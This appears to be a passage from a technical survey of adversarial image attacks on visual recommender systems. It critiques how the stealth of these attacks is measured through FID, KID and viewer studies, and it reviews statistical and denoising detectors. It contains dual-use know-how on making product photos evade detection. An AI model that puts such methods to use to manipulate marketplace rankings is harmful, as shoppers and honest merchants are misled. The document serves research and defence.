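The image quality comparison has a similar problem, because AIP's epsilon of 32 applies to the finished photo, while IPDGI's epsilon of 16 does not. AIP also gained almost nothing from its larger epsilon in this test, so an attacker would have reduced it to 4 or 8, with much less visible noise and probably little loss of exposure.

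Ling, Wang and colleagues (2025) also got weak results from AIP. In *AUV-Fusion*, they ran INSA, the insider attack, and EXPA with an epsilon of 32 on Amazon men's clothing. Against DVBPR, EXPA reached a hit rate of 0.00024, compared with 0.0646 in the original paper, and INSA reached 0.00028, compared with 0.7211. But they tested the attacks in a black-box setting and with 100 rounds instead of the 5,000 that Liu and Larson used for EXPA. AIP seems to depend heavily on access to the right image network, so poor results without that access are weak evidence of how well it works when the attacker has it. Ling and colleagues describe IPDGI but did not run it.

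### An ordinary picture can still be a different picture

Chen and colleagues argue that their images would be imperceptible because they still come "from the normal image distribution". Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Recommender Systems* that a diffusion model learns to generate samples from the same distribution as its training data. But such a sample need not resemble any particular photo. If a brown shoe in a photo is recoloured red, the new image can fit the distribution even though the change is obvious beside the original.

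Fitting the distribution is a better argument that an image is unsuspicious, but it is incomplete for IPDGI. Its diffusion model was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, not on Amazon product pictures, so the distribution it learned may not match what shoppers expect of a bottle on a white background. For example, the model could blur or distort the small print on a label. The perturbation and the penalty also push the image away from what the model would generate by itself.

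Two parts of the method keep the photo close to the original. One is the small number of noise steps, which leaves most of the photo intact. The other is the penalty, for which Chen and colleagues print this formula:

p(x₀ | xₜ) = exp(ξ × ‖x₀ − xₜ‖)

The bars stand for the distance between the original and the current image, and ξ sets the strength of the penalty. At each step, the method moves the image in the direction that increases p. As printed, p grows with the distance, so the method would push the image away from the original. A minus sign before ξ would correct this. Chen and colleagues clearly meant the penalty to keep the image close to the original, since they write that a larger ξ makes the images more similar.

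Chen and colleagues' results leave some doubt about which version they ran. They report that ER@5 rose with ξ and that FID, a distance between sets of images, followed a very similar trend. If FID also rose, the images became less like the originals as the penalty grew stronger, which is what we would expect from the formula without the minus sign. But they may have meant that both measures improved, in which case FID fell.

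The size of the penalty is unclear too. The paper calls it a mean squared error, but the printed formula is a plain distance, whose gradient always has a length of 1. With that formula, the common noise schedule and the default ξ of 15, the penalty could move colour values by only about 0.02 levels on average over all 15 steps. Either the program uses another formula, or the photo stays close to the original almost entirely because the attack adds so little noise.

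Even a correct and strong penalty would not guarantee that people see no change because, like an average SSIM, it can allow a visible flaw in one small area. It also works against the attack, since pulling the image toward the original tends to undo the perturbation.

Chen and colleagues base their claim of stealth on example pictures and on FID scores far lower than AIP's, and they did not test the images with viewers.

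### Attacks that limit something other than pixels

Many later attacks also use diffusion models but alter the image in a latent space, a compressed description from which a decoder rebuilds the picture. Ling and colleagues, for instance, describe an image of 150,528 colour values with 3,136 numbers. Each number stands for 48 colour values on average, so a small change to one can alter the shape or colour of a whole patch. A limit on changes in the latent space therefore does not determine how much any pixel can change.

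In *SC-DAG*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to recommenders and criticise earlier attacks for not controlling changes to pixels. Their method finds the contours of meaningful regions in the photo and concentrates the perturbation there. It then guides a diffusion model in latent space toward a reference item, chosen for its popularity and its similarity to the target item.

If the product is textured, keeping the perturbation on it could make the change harder to see. But shoppers look at the product more closely than at the background, and a change to the product may also mislead them about what they will receive. *SC-DAG* claims "strong perceptual indistinguishability" in its abstract but mentions no test with viewers there.

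Attacks on other AI systems limit different things. Wang (2026), in *Decision Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*, attacks an image classifier using only its yes-or-no answers. The attack gradually reduces the added noise and the strength of the diffusion model's guidance to keep the picture realistic. Kang, Yeon and Singh (2025), in *TRAP*, use a diffusion model to change the meaning of selected areas of an image, so that an AI agent viewing it makes the choice the attacker wants. Neither attack limits how much a colour value can change.

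An image made with a diffusion model can still fall outside the distribution of natural images. *Beyond Single Point Perturbation* reports that in existing attacks, small deviations add up during denoising and push the images away from natural ones. Its own method adjusts the image at several stages of denoising to keep it close to what the model would normally produce.

Few researchers have checked such claims with enough viewers. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) reviewed attacks that set no limit on pixel changes and found that many papers either did not evaluate image quality or used only automatic scores. They cite five diffusion-based attacks, and list three as evaluated only with automatic scores and one as evaluated by human raters. They considered none of the earlier viewer tests adequate, often because the papers left out details such as how many participants the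 test needed or whether participants were paying attention.

In their own test, people see each image alone and rate whether it looks modified. An attack passes if the average rating for its images is within 0.2 points of the average for unaltered images from the same source. The comparison uses the same source because old, low-quality photographs can look odd without any manipulation.

Fazlija and colleagues screened participants for colour blindness and checked that they understood the task. The 346 people who took part gave more than 34,000 ratings for three diffusion-based attacks and three that change colours. None of the six attacks produced imperceptible images by this standard.

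These attacks targeted image classifiers and used ImageNet photographs. The participants also knew to look for modifications. IPDGI adds only light noise and may change a photo less. But the result contradicts the general assumption that people will accept an image as unaltered because a diffusion model produced it.

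## What the Fréchet Inception Distance says about visibility

Chen and colleagues compared the photos altered by AIP and IPDGI with the originals and got these values for the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID):

| Dataset | FID, AIP | FID, IPDGI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Beauty | 114.55 | 14.25 |
| Amazon Baby | 265.48 | 22.54 |

They interpret a lower FID as a sign of a less perceptible attack and describe the differences as improvements in image quality of 87.56% and 91.51%. But FID compares two collections of images, so it doesn't directly measure whether a shopper looking at a single photo would notice the attack.

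### From two collections of photos to one number

To compute FID, a program runs every image through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and records 2,048 features for each image. It then compares the averages and the spread of these features in the two collections:

FID = ‖μₒ − μₐ‖² + Tr(Cₒ + Cₐ − 2(CₒCₐ)^½)

The subscript o stands for the original photos and a for the altered ones. μ is a list of the means of the 2,048 features. The first term is the squared Euclidean distance between the two lists of means. C is the covariance matrix, a 2,048 by 2,048 table of how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. Tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The power of ½ is a matrix square root, which gives the original matrix when multiplied by itself.

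With only one feature, the formula becomes much simpler:

FID = (μₒ − μₐ)² + (σₒ − σₐ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation. FID is 0 when both collections have the same mean and the same spread.

If the features in both collections are normally distributed, FID is the smallest average squared distance that the features of one collection would have to move to match the distribution of the other. For other distributions, FID does not measure differences that leave the means and covariances unchanged.

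### A score of zero when every photo has changed

Suppose the FID is computed from a single feature, which is −1 for one original photo and +1 for the other. An attack swaps the two values. The original and attacked sets both have a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation, so the FID is 0 even though both photos have changed.

If a shop mixes up the photos of 100 products so that every listing shows the wrong item, the collection still contains the same 100 photos, and its FID from the original collection is 0. FID doesn't depend on which altered photo belongs to which original, so Chen and colleagues are wrong to write that "if FID is 0, there will be no difference between the two images".

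Swapping photos is an extreme case, but smaller changes can also have little effect on FID. The table compares FID with the average squared change in the feature of each image:

| Change | Average squared change per image | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Swap −1 and +1 | 4 | 0 |
| Raise −1 and +1 by 0.5 each | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| In a very large collection with a standard deviation of 1, move each value at random by about 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.000025 |

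FID reflects the full change when all images change in the same direction. Changes that vary randomly from image to image barely affect it in a large collection, because they leave the mean in place and widen the spread only slightly.

FID can therefore be much smaller than the average squared change in the features, but it can't be larger. (If the program divides by n − 1 when it computes the covariances of n images, the upper limit rises by a factor of n/(n − 1), or 1.2 for six images.) A high FID proves that the attack moved the features a long way, but FID can also be low after a large change.

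### How many photos the scores describe

In describing their experiments, Chen and colleagues do not say how many images they used to compute FID. They most likely compared the photos of the target items, 112 on Beauty and 6 on Baby, with the originals of those photos.

Two other possible comparisons fit the Baby scores poorly. If they compared the 6 altered photos with all 1,009 originals, even unaltered photos would probably score far above 22.54, because six photos lack the variety of a whole catalogue. If they compared two full catalogues that differed in only six photos, a FID of 265.48 would require an implausibly large average squared change of about 44,600 per altered photo. They may also have altered more photos just for this test, but they do not mention this.

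A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, but six photos provide only 12,288 feature values from which to estimate them. Once the mean is subtracted, n photos can vary in at most n − 1 directions, so the estimated matrix has a rank of at most 5 for Baby and 111 for Beauty, with no variation in any other direction.

When FID is computed from independent samples, too few images make it too high on average. Two random samples from the same catalogue should have an FID of 0, but they contain different products, and the formula counts this chance difference as a real one. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for normally distributed features and a known reference collection, the error from this bias can grow in proportion to d²/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of images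 sampled. In some of the paper's tests with generated images, the usual estimate was still noticeably too high with 300,000 images.

Using the same number of images for both attacks would not necessarily make the comparison fair. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the size of the bias also depends on the image generator. They trained two generators of identical design and found that which one had the better FID depended on the sample size. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, constructed an example with 2,048 features in which FID consistently ranked two distributions wrongly, even with 50,000 images.

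These results do not apply directly if Chen and colleagues compared each altered photo with its own original. The two collections would then contain the same products, and unaltered photos would have an FID of 0 even with six images. A small number of photos would still raise the score, because random changes do not cancel out as they do in a large collection. With a single photo, the FID would be the squared change in its features, or about 0.01 instead of 0.000025 in the last row of the table above.

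Both attacks have a higher FID on Baby, by a factor of 2.3 for AIP and 1.6 for IPDGI. The attacks may distort baby products more, or the difference may come partly or entirely from Baby having fewer photos. If there were six, one badly distorted picture could account for much of the score, and the results would be weak evidence of how either attack would affect other baby products.

Later methods for correcting the bias would not help with such a small sample. Chong and Forsyth compute FID at several sample sizes n, plot it against 1/n and extend the line to an unlimited number of images. The simplest version of this extrapolation that Chen, Li and colleagues describe splits the images into groups of one third and two thirds, which would be two and four images for a set of six photos. One of their improved methods is about as accurate with 10,000 images as Chong and Forsyth's is with 50,000,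 but no marketplace attack in this literature alters anywhere near 10,000 photos.

### What the gap between the attacks supports

The FID difference between AIP and IPDGI is probably too large to be an accident of sampling, at least on Beauty. This suggests that AIP's photos, as a collection, are further from the originals in Inception's feature space than IPDGI's. Chen and colleagues' example pictures also show visible distortion in AIP's images and much less in their own. FID rose when they increased IPDGI's epsilon from 16 to 256, so it responds at least roughly to the strength of the attack.

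The percentages exaggerate the gap because FID is a squared distance. If every image moved half as far in the same direction, FID would fall by 75%. Taking square roots puts AIP's photos 2.8 times as far from the originals as IPDGI's on Beauty and 3.4 times as far on Baby, though neither ratio measures how much easier the changes are to see.

It is also unclear whether 14.25 is a low score for this task. Chen and colleagues could have computed FID for photos of the same products that the diffusion model redrew without a perturbation, or that were saved again as JPEG files. If this harmless processing also gave a score of about 14, the attack would add little that FID can detect, whereas a score of 2 would make the result look less favourable. A fairer comparison would also include AIP at epsilons below 32.

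FID can be high even when a paired score such as LPIPS is very good. *DASH* (2025), a paper on combining existing attacks, reports an average LPIPS of 0.0025 and an FID of 57.58 for an attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. For another attack, on the related CIFAR-100 collection, LPIPS was 0.0191 and FID was 60.31. The second LPIPS is nearly eight times the first, but the FID values differ by only 5%. Both FID values are about four times IPDGI's score on Beauty, but the images and sample sizes differ too much to conclude that IPDGI is less visible than these attacks.

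One possible reason for high FID scores is that the network behind FID, like the one behind LPIPS, may react to patterns that people cannot see. Bińkowski and colleagues note that fixed network features "can easily be tricked", citing adversarial examples.

### Agreement with human ratings

Researchers mainly use FID to assess image generators, and its record there is mixed. Chong and Forsyth, who criticise how others estimate it, still write that it seems to correspond well with human judgments of image quality and diversity. They cite earlier work for this claim and did not test it themselves.

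*Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (2024), however, compared several measures with experienced readers' ratings of synthetic breast-screening images and found that FID tended to rank the images in the opposite order from the readers. RadFID, a version that uses features from a network trained on medical images, did even worse. Replacing Inception with a network trained on the relevant kind of image therefore does not guarantee better agreement with people.

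*Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) cites experiments on ordinary generated pictures in which ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences, matched people's rankings better than FID did. *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on generated medical images, reports that the researchers who introduced CMMD, a newer measure, found that FID can contradict human raters, miss gradual improvements and even improve when images are distorted.

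*Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of methods for hiding people's identities in photos, reports that researchers who use image generators for this almost always give FID and LPIPS scores. Those who use adversarial perturbations rarely do, because the perturbations change the pixels so little. The survey describes LPIPS as strongly correlated with human judgment but SSIM as a poor match for heavily perturbed images.

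Most of these comparisons concern how good or realistic an image looks, and none tests whether FID predicts if people will notice a perturbation in a product photo.

### KID, CMMD and newer measures

Bińkowski and colleagues proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) as an alternative. It uses the same Inception features but compares them with a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two sets of features are. For n originals xᵢ and n altered photos yⱼ, the estimate is

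KID = average of k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + average of k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2 × average of k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two averages leave out comparisons of a photo with itself. KID is close to 0 if photos are, on average, as similar across the two collections as they are within each one. It does not assume normally distributed features. For independent samples it is unbiased at any sample size, although results from small samples can vary widely.

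KID would not solve the problem with IPDGI's photos, because altered photos of the same products are not independent of the originals. In the example with the values −1 and +1, the kernel (xy + 1)³ gives 0 for two different values and 8 for two equal ones. The first two averages are 0 and the third is 4, so KID is −8, as it would be if nobody had changed the photos. KID is negative here because each photo in one collection has an exact match in the other, which would be very unlikely in independent samples.

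CMMD is similar but uses a different kernel and features from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. With enough independent images, this kernel can detect differences between feature distributions that have the same means and covariances. *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* (2026) also describes the Fréchet distance computed with CLIP features. The paper's own measure, CCDM, compares images within groups defined by their metadata, such as the kind of scene. A marketplace could similarly compare shoes with shoes and bottles with bottles, so that a different mix of products would not look like a change in image quality.

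*HistoFID* (2026), a study of generated tissue images, keeps the Fréchet distance but tries to make its values easier to interpret. It compares each score with a reference value from the same number of images, computes distances with several networks, and separately measures how realistic and how varied the images are. A reference value would also make IPDGI's scores easier to interpret, but it could not show which photos had changed. Any measure that compares only the two distributions, including CMMD, would still miss the mixed-up product photos.

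### A study that could measure visibility

A proper test of IPDGI would report separate results for paired scores, human viewers and a statistical detector. Researchers should first adjust the attacks to raise the exposure rate by the same amount. Otherwise, one attack might look better only because it changes the photo less and promotes the product less. The test should also include photos that the diffusion model redrew without a perturbation and photos resaved as JPEGs, to show how much ordinary processing affects each result.

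The paired part would compare every altered photo with its original, using the largest pixel change, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. The researchers should report scores for the worst photos and the worst region within each photo, as well as the averages.

Ling and colleagues tested whether people could tell original product photos from altered versions. After five practice trials, 100 volunteers saw 50 pairs of photos, half from Amazon and half from Tradesy, and had to identify the original in each pair. Each pair stayed on the screen for five seconds, a limit meant to reflect how long people typically look at a product online. A score of 0.5 means the volunteers chose each version equally often, which Ling and colleagues interpret as complete indistinguishability.

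That interpretation is too strong for an average over many pairs. If an attack makes half of the photos grainy and the other half brighter, people might recognise every original paired with a grainy copy but mistake every brighter copy for the original. The average would be 0.5 even though every change was visible. Asking people to find the odd one out among three photos, two of which are identical, avoids this problem because they only need to see a difference.

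People who guessed in such a test would be right a third of the time. Before starting, the researchers would have to set the accuracy above which the change counts as perceptible. If that limit were 40% and people were really guessing, about 330 independent answers would give an 80% chance of showing that the true rate is below the limit. Answers from the same person or about the same photo are not independent, so the study would need a good number of both people and products, and six products would be too few.

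To also test whether the altered photos arouse suspicion, the researchers would need a second group of shoppers who do not know about the attack. These shoppers would browse an ordinary results page with one altered photo and no original beside it, and the researchers would record whether they comment on the photo, avoid the product or report it. A control group would see the same page with the original photo.

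Detecting rare reactions requires a test with many shoppers. If none of 300 shoppers notices anything, the true rate of noticing could still be about 1%. At that rate, if a photo reached 24,000 users, as in Liu and Larson's strongest attack on DVBPR, about 240 of them would notice something.

To test statistical stealth, the researchers would train a detector on photos of some products and test it on photos of others, so that it could not succeed by memorizing the originals. They would set its threshold in advance using unaltered photos, then report how many altered photos it detects and how many unaltered ones it flags by mistake. The detector should examine photos one at a time.

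## Statistical tests and detectors that look for altered images

A platform that looks for altered photos usually doesn't have the originals, but it has a large catalogue of photos it believes are genuine. Statistical tests can compare a batch of new uploads with this catalogue and often detect changes that people cannot see. Judging a single photo is much harder, but a marketplace has to do this when a merchant uploads only one.

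### How a two-sample test works

A two-sample test starts from the null hypothesis that two sets of images come from the same distribution. It rejects this hypothesis if the sets differ more than chance would explain. Researchers often measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For reference photos x and new photos y, its square is

MMD² = average of k(x, x′) + average of k(y, y′) − 2 × average of k(x, y)

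Here x′ and y′ are other photos from the same set as x and y, and k is a kernel, as in KID, which is itself a squared MMD computed from Inception features. MMD tests often use a Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The kernel equals 1 for identical images and falls toward 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. If σ is far too small, almost every pair of photos scores near 0, and if it is far too large, almost every pair scores near 1. In both cases, MMD hardly responds to a difference between the sets.

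To test whether the MMD² value could be due to chance, the program repeatedly mixes all the photos together, divides them at random into two sets of the original sizes and recomputes MMD². If the real value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test rejects the null hypothesis.

A test set up this way raises a false alarm for about 5% of unaltered batches. Its power is the share of altered batches it detects. Power means little without the false-alarm rate, since a test that flagged every batch would have 100% power.

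### Why a batch reveals what one image hides

Suppose an attack raises some statistic of an image, such as the amount of fine grain, by 0.1 standard deviations. The values for altered and unaltered photos then overlap almost completely. If half of all photos are altered and the values are normally distributed, the best possible guess about a single photo is right about 52% of the time.

The average of a batch varies much less than a single value because its standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of photos. For 1,000 photos this is about 0.032 standard deviations, so a shift of 0.1 standard deviations puts the average about 3.2 standard errors above a known reference mean. The table shows how often a test for such an increase would detect the attack at a 5% false-alarm rate.

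| Altered photos in the batch | Shift in standard errors | Batches detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 94% |

If the platform has to estimate the reference mean from another 1,000 photos, the shift falls to 2.2 standard errors and the detection rate to 72%.

Unaltered photos in the batch weaken the signal much more. If a tenth of the photos are altered, the average moves by 0.01 standard deviations, and the platform needs 100,000 photos to reach 3.2 standard errors again. With one altered photo among 1,000, the test would flag the batch about as often as a batch with none.

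The example shows why a detector's success with batches is weak evidence that it can judge single images. It doesn't prove that single images are impossible to judge, because a real detector can combine many statistics, and some attacks shift them by far more than 0.1 standard deviations.

### From handwritten digits to photographs

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) applied an MMD test with a Gaussian kernel to handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data. They counted an attack as confidently detected at a given batch size only if the test rejected the null hypothesis in all 200 runs. Digits altered with FGSM met this criterion at a batch size of 50. The epsilon was 0.275 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 70 grey levels, more than twice Liu and Larson's limit of 32.

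Attacks that changed few pixels were harder to detect. The test needed 100 images to detect an attack that changed an average of 16 pixels, and even with 500 images it could not confidently detect one that changed an average of one pixel. Unaltered digits passed the test about 95% of the time, as expected.

The method did not work as well on photographs. Carlini and Wagner found that the test usually failed to distinguish adversarial images from natural ones. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, repeated the experiment on the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10 and reached the same conclusion. They gave three reasons for the failure and a remedy for each:

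- A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels is a poor measure of similarity between complex images. They added features from the second-to-last layer of a trained classifier, where natural and adversarial images differ more.
- Earlier tests did not adjust the kernel's settings to the task. They chose settings that maximised the estimated power, using part of the images for this and the rest for the test.
- Adversarial images may not be independent of each other, for instance if an attacker makes several from one original. Shuffling assumes independence, and without it the false-alarm rate can rise well above 5%. They replaced shuffling with the wild bootstrap, a method that allows for dependence by using random weights that are themselves related.

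Their kernel, used in a test called SAMMD, is

k(x, y) = [(1 − c) × s(x, y) + c] × q(x, y)

where s is a Gaussian kernel on the classifier's features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the images themselves, and c is a number between 0 and 1.

Gao and colleagues tested SAMMD mainly on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. Their main comparisons used batches of 500 images and epsilons from 6 to 20. Against six kinds of attack, SAMMD had the highest power of the tests they compared. It also worked well when its features came from a different network than the one under attack, so a platform may not need to know which network the attacker used.

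Gao and colleagues also tried MMD with two feature sets common in single-image detectors. Both versions flagged natural images far more than 5% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the features' sensitivity to any perturbation. That sensitivity would be a serious problem on a marketplace full of edited photos.

### Smaller batches and mixed batches

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, tested SAMMD with far fewer images. On CIFAR-10, against PGD with an epsilon of 4 and at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, SAMMD detected 29% of batches of 10 images and 83% of batches of 50. A 2025 defence by Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues also applies MMD to a classifier's features, and Zhou and colleagues list it among the methods that often need large batches.

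They argue that MMD responds mainly to a shift in the average features, while attacks also change how widely the features spread and how stable they are. Their first measure, variance discrepancy (VD), compares the spread of the two sets. With a Gaussian kernel, the spread of a set is

V = 1 − average similarity between different images in the set

and VD is the squared difference between the two values of V. The second measure adds random noise to each image several times and records how its features vary in response. Adversarial images often lie close to the border between two classes, so their features should be less stable. USAD combines both measures in one test.

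The table shows the share of batches that each test flagged, again with PGD and an epsilon of 4.

| Batch | SAMMD | VD alone | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 images, all altered | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 images, all altered | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 images, 30 altered | 34% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 images, 20 altered | 20% | 99.8% | 90% |
| 50 images, 10 altered | 5% | 78% | 35% |
| 50 images, none altered | 4% | 6% | 4% |

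An epsilon of 4 is close to the limit of what people can see in fine patterns, yet VD and USAD flagged every batch of ten images altered at that level. A change that is hard to see can therefore still be easy to detect statistically in a batch. When only 10 of 50 images were altered, SAMMD flagged hardly more batches than when none were.

These conditions favoured the detector, because the tests used features from the classifier under attack and the attack was designed to cause a wrong label. A recommendation attack may leave different traces. In Liu and Larson's EXPA attack, the merchant makes a photo's features resemble those of popular jeans. If this succeeds, one altered photo may have features like those of ordinary jeans. A large batch would be easier to detect, because the photos would all resemble the same jeans and their features would vary unusually little.

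### One photo from one merchant

MMD² and VD both include a term that compares new photos with each other, so neither can be computed in full for a single new photo. The platform could leave this term out and check whether the photo lies unusually far from the reference set, but this is a weak test. Grosse and colleagues tried their test and other simple ways of finding outliers on single inputs, and many of these methods could not handle the data with good confidence. Zhou and colleagues cite Florian Tramèr's argument that detecting individual adversarial images is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly.

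Another option is to train a detector on known attacks. Grosse and colleagues trained a digit classifier with an extra class for adversarial images. It detected more than 99% of FGSM images with an epsilon of 0.2 or more and 84% of images from the attack that changes a few pixels. But it had trained on digits altered by the same attacks, and a platform doesn't know which attack a merchant will use.

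Putting all of a merchant's photos in one batch would create a different problem, because a test could flag honest merchants too. An honest shoe shop may take 50 photos with the same camera, on the same table and under the same lamp. These photos clearly come from a different distribution than the whole catalogue, so a powerful test should reject the null hypothesis. As Zhou and colleagues point out, these tests detect differences between distributions, whatever the cause. Similarly, a test would probably flag the hundreds of versions of one photo that Cohen and colleagues' black-box attacker uploads, but mainly because they all show the same product.

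Ordinary editing can also move the statistics further than an attack does. Grosse and colleagues measured the MMD between training digits and several other sets:

| Digits compared with the training set | MMD |
|---|---|
| Unaltered test digits | 0.105 |
| FGSM, epsilon about 18 levels | 0.281 |
| Mirror images | 0.306 |
| FGSM, epsilon about 70 levels | 0.603 |
| Blurred | 1.021 |

The paper's text states that blurring significantly raised only a second distance measure, but MMD rises almost tenfold in the printed values. These figures don't carry over directly to product photos, because mirroring makes a digit look wrong but not a shoe. Still, merchants routinely crop, brighten and compress their pictures, remove backgrounds and add new ones with AI tools. If the reference set contains mostly older photos, a growing share of AI-generated backgrounds would look like a change in the distribution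 even without an attack.

Zhou and colleagues examined one benign change and found that their two measures still clearly separated batches with that change from adversarial ones. A platform could add edited and generated photos to its reference set. This would reduce false alarms, but a more varied set can make a faint perturbation harder to detect.

False alarms matter because adversarial photos are probably rare. Suppose merchants upload 100,000 photos a day, 100 of which are adversarial. A detector that catches 95% of the adversarial photos and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones would produce 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so about one flagged photo in 54 would be adversarial. If a fifth of the honest photos had edits that raised their false-alarm rate to 30%, false alarms would double to 9,990. For even half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about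 one honest photo in 1,000.

Reviewers would have trouble sorting out these alarms. With an epsilon of 4, they may see nothing wrong in a photo that the detector has correctly flagged.

Testing photos in batches does not avoid the problem. A platform that tests one batch of 50 new photos every minute, with a false-alarm rate of 5% per test, would get about 72 false alarms a day. After a correct alarm, it would still have to find the altered photo among the 50. Zhou and colleagues describe a way to rank images by how much each contributes to the result, but the guaranteed limit on false alarms applies only to the batch as a whole.

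### Reconstructing the missing original

*Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* describes a framework in which a denoising network reconstructs each uploaded photo as an estimate of the missing original, and a detection network compares the upload with the reconstruction. Denoising should remove an adversarial perturbation, so an adversarial photo should differ more from its reconstruction than a clean photo, which should change little.

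The researchers trained the denoising network on pairs of clean and attacked product photos. The network learns to produce an image close to the clean photo both in its pixels and in its features at three stages of ResNet50, a public image network. Matching the features matters because perturbations that are faint in the pixels grow stronger as they pass through the layers. In one version, the program also shrinks the denoised photo by a random amount, from 224 pixels to as few as 212, and pads it back to full size to disturb whatever remains of the perturbation.

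The detection network turns each image into a list of 128 numbers. It learns to place the clean photo and both redrawn versions close together and the attacked photo far away. The program flags an upload if its distance from the redrawn version exceeds 0.2.

The researchers first tested whether the redrawn photos restored the quality of recommendations. They used FGSM and PGD to make the recommender less accurate, with an epsilon of 16. The recommender then ranked an item that the user had chosen among 100 random others. These are the hit rates for the top ten (HR@10) with VBPR on Amazon men's clothing:

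| Photos | No defence | Denoising | Denoising and random resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.4261 | 0.4260 | 0.4257 |
| FGSM | 0.0286 | 0.4103 | 0.4090 |
| PGD | 0.0000 | 0.0892 | 0.2719 |

The defence did almost no harm to clean photos and nearly undid the FGSM attack. Against PGD, denoising alone left the hit rate slightly below the 0.099 or so expected from a random ranking. Random resizing recovered almost two thirds of the original rate.

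The results for a second recommender, DVBPR, cannot count as independent confirmation. Apart from rounding, every printed value is 1.112 times the matching value for VBPR, on both datasets and with every attack and defence. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce such a constant ratio.

The researchers also tested the framework against attacks that promote an item. On Amazon men's clothing, it reduced the average rise in the predicted score by at least 95% for AIP and by 86% to 92% for the PGD version of TAaMR. They do not report how many users still saw the promoted items near the top of their lists. Their version of AIP may differ from the original. At epsilons of 16 and 32, EXPA raised scores more than INSA, although INSA optimises the scores directly and EXPA only imitates a popular item.

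To measure detection, they used 1,000 adversarial and 1,000 clean photos. The table shows the share that the program classified correctly.

| Dataset | Epsilon 8 | Epsilon 16 | Epsilon 32 | Epsilon 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon men's clothing | 88.3% | 94.6% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Amazon fashion | 95.2% | 96.7% | 96.4% | 96.1% |

The detection network was trained only on FGSM images with an epsilon of 16, but it also performed well at other attack strengths. These results show that a detector can classify single product photos far better than chance, at least when the attacks are similar to those in its training data.

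The detector's accuracy would be less impressive on a marketplace, where far fewer than half of the photos are adversarial. Suppose the detector makes errors equally often on clean and adversarial photos, and one upload in 1,000 is adversarial. At the 96.6% accuracy for men's clothing with an epsilon of 32, about one in 36 flagged photos would be adversarial. At the 88.3% accuracy with an epsilon of 8, about one in 134 would be. The researchers did not test an epsilon of 4, at which INSA already achieves most of its effect on VBPR.

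The paper examines one possible source of false alarms, strong random noise added to clean photos. With this noise, the detector still classified 95.2% of the test images correctly, compared with 72.1% for an adapted version of an existing method. But honest merchants don't add random noise to their pictures, and the detection tests did not cover compressed or retouched photos or photos with AI-generated backgrounds. The paper leaves distinguishing attacks from JPEG compression to future work.

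The researchers chose the 0.2 threshold by looking at the distances of clean and adversarial images, and they do not mention using a separate set of photos for this. If they used the test images, accuracy on new photos could be somewhat lower. They also give no detection accuracy for AIP or TAaMR.

A platform could use the denoising network without the detector by computing features from the denoised version of every photo. The platform would not have to decide which merchants to accuse, and it would not remove honest listings because of false alarms. Shoppers would still see the uploaded photo, including any visible noise.

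Any detector can fail against attackers who know how it works, because they can choose changes that it does not recognise.

### Adversarial images made with diffusion models

It is unclear how well these methods would detect IPDGI's redrawn photos. Chen and colleagues reported rankings and image quality, but no results from a detector or a two-sample test. *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* included no attacks made with a diffusion model.

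IPDGI's low FID does not settle whether a platform could detect the altered photos either, since Chen and colleagues apparently compared them with the originals. A platform without the originals would have to compare them with photos of other products, and the differences between products could easily hide a shift of that size.

IPDGI images might be harder to catch than FGSM or PGD images with a detector based on reconstruction. The diffusion model has already removed noise from the photo, so a second denoising network may have little left to remove. The distance between the upload and its reconstruction would then be small, as it is for a clean photo. But if part of the perturbation survives and still affects the recommender, the detection network might respond to it too. Only a test on the finished photos could show which effect is stronger.

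In work on image classifiers, Zhou and colleagues mention a detector that uses diffusion models to identify single adversarial images, and report that it is vulnerable to attacks that also use diffusion models. This casts doubt on whether such a detector would reliably catch IPDGI, although IPDGI, unlike those attacks, was not designed to evade it.

A platform could instead look for signs that an image comes from a diffusion model. It could, for example, have such a model reconstruct the image and measure the error. The model should reproduce an image it generated more easily than a camera photo, so a small error would be suspicious. The framework for recommenders treats a large difference as suspicious, so a threshold from one method cannot simply be reused for the other.

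IPDGI's photos may not fit either pattern. The redrawing probably preserves most of the original photo, so the diffusion model's traces could be weak. Detecting them would show only that someone had used a diffusion model, and many honest merchants use the same kind of software to replace a background or remove a crease from a shirt.

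## Attacks that combine image changes with text or user data

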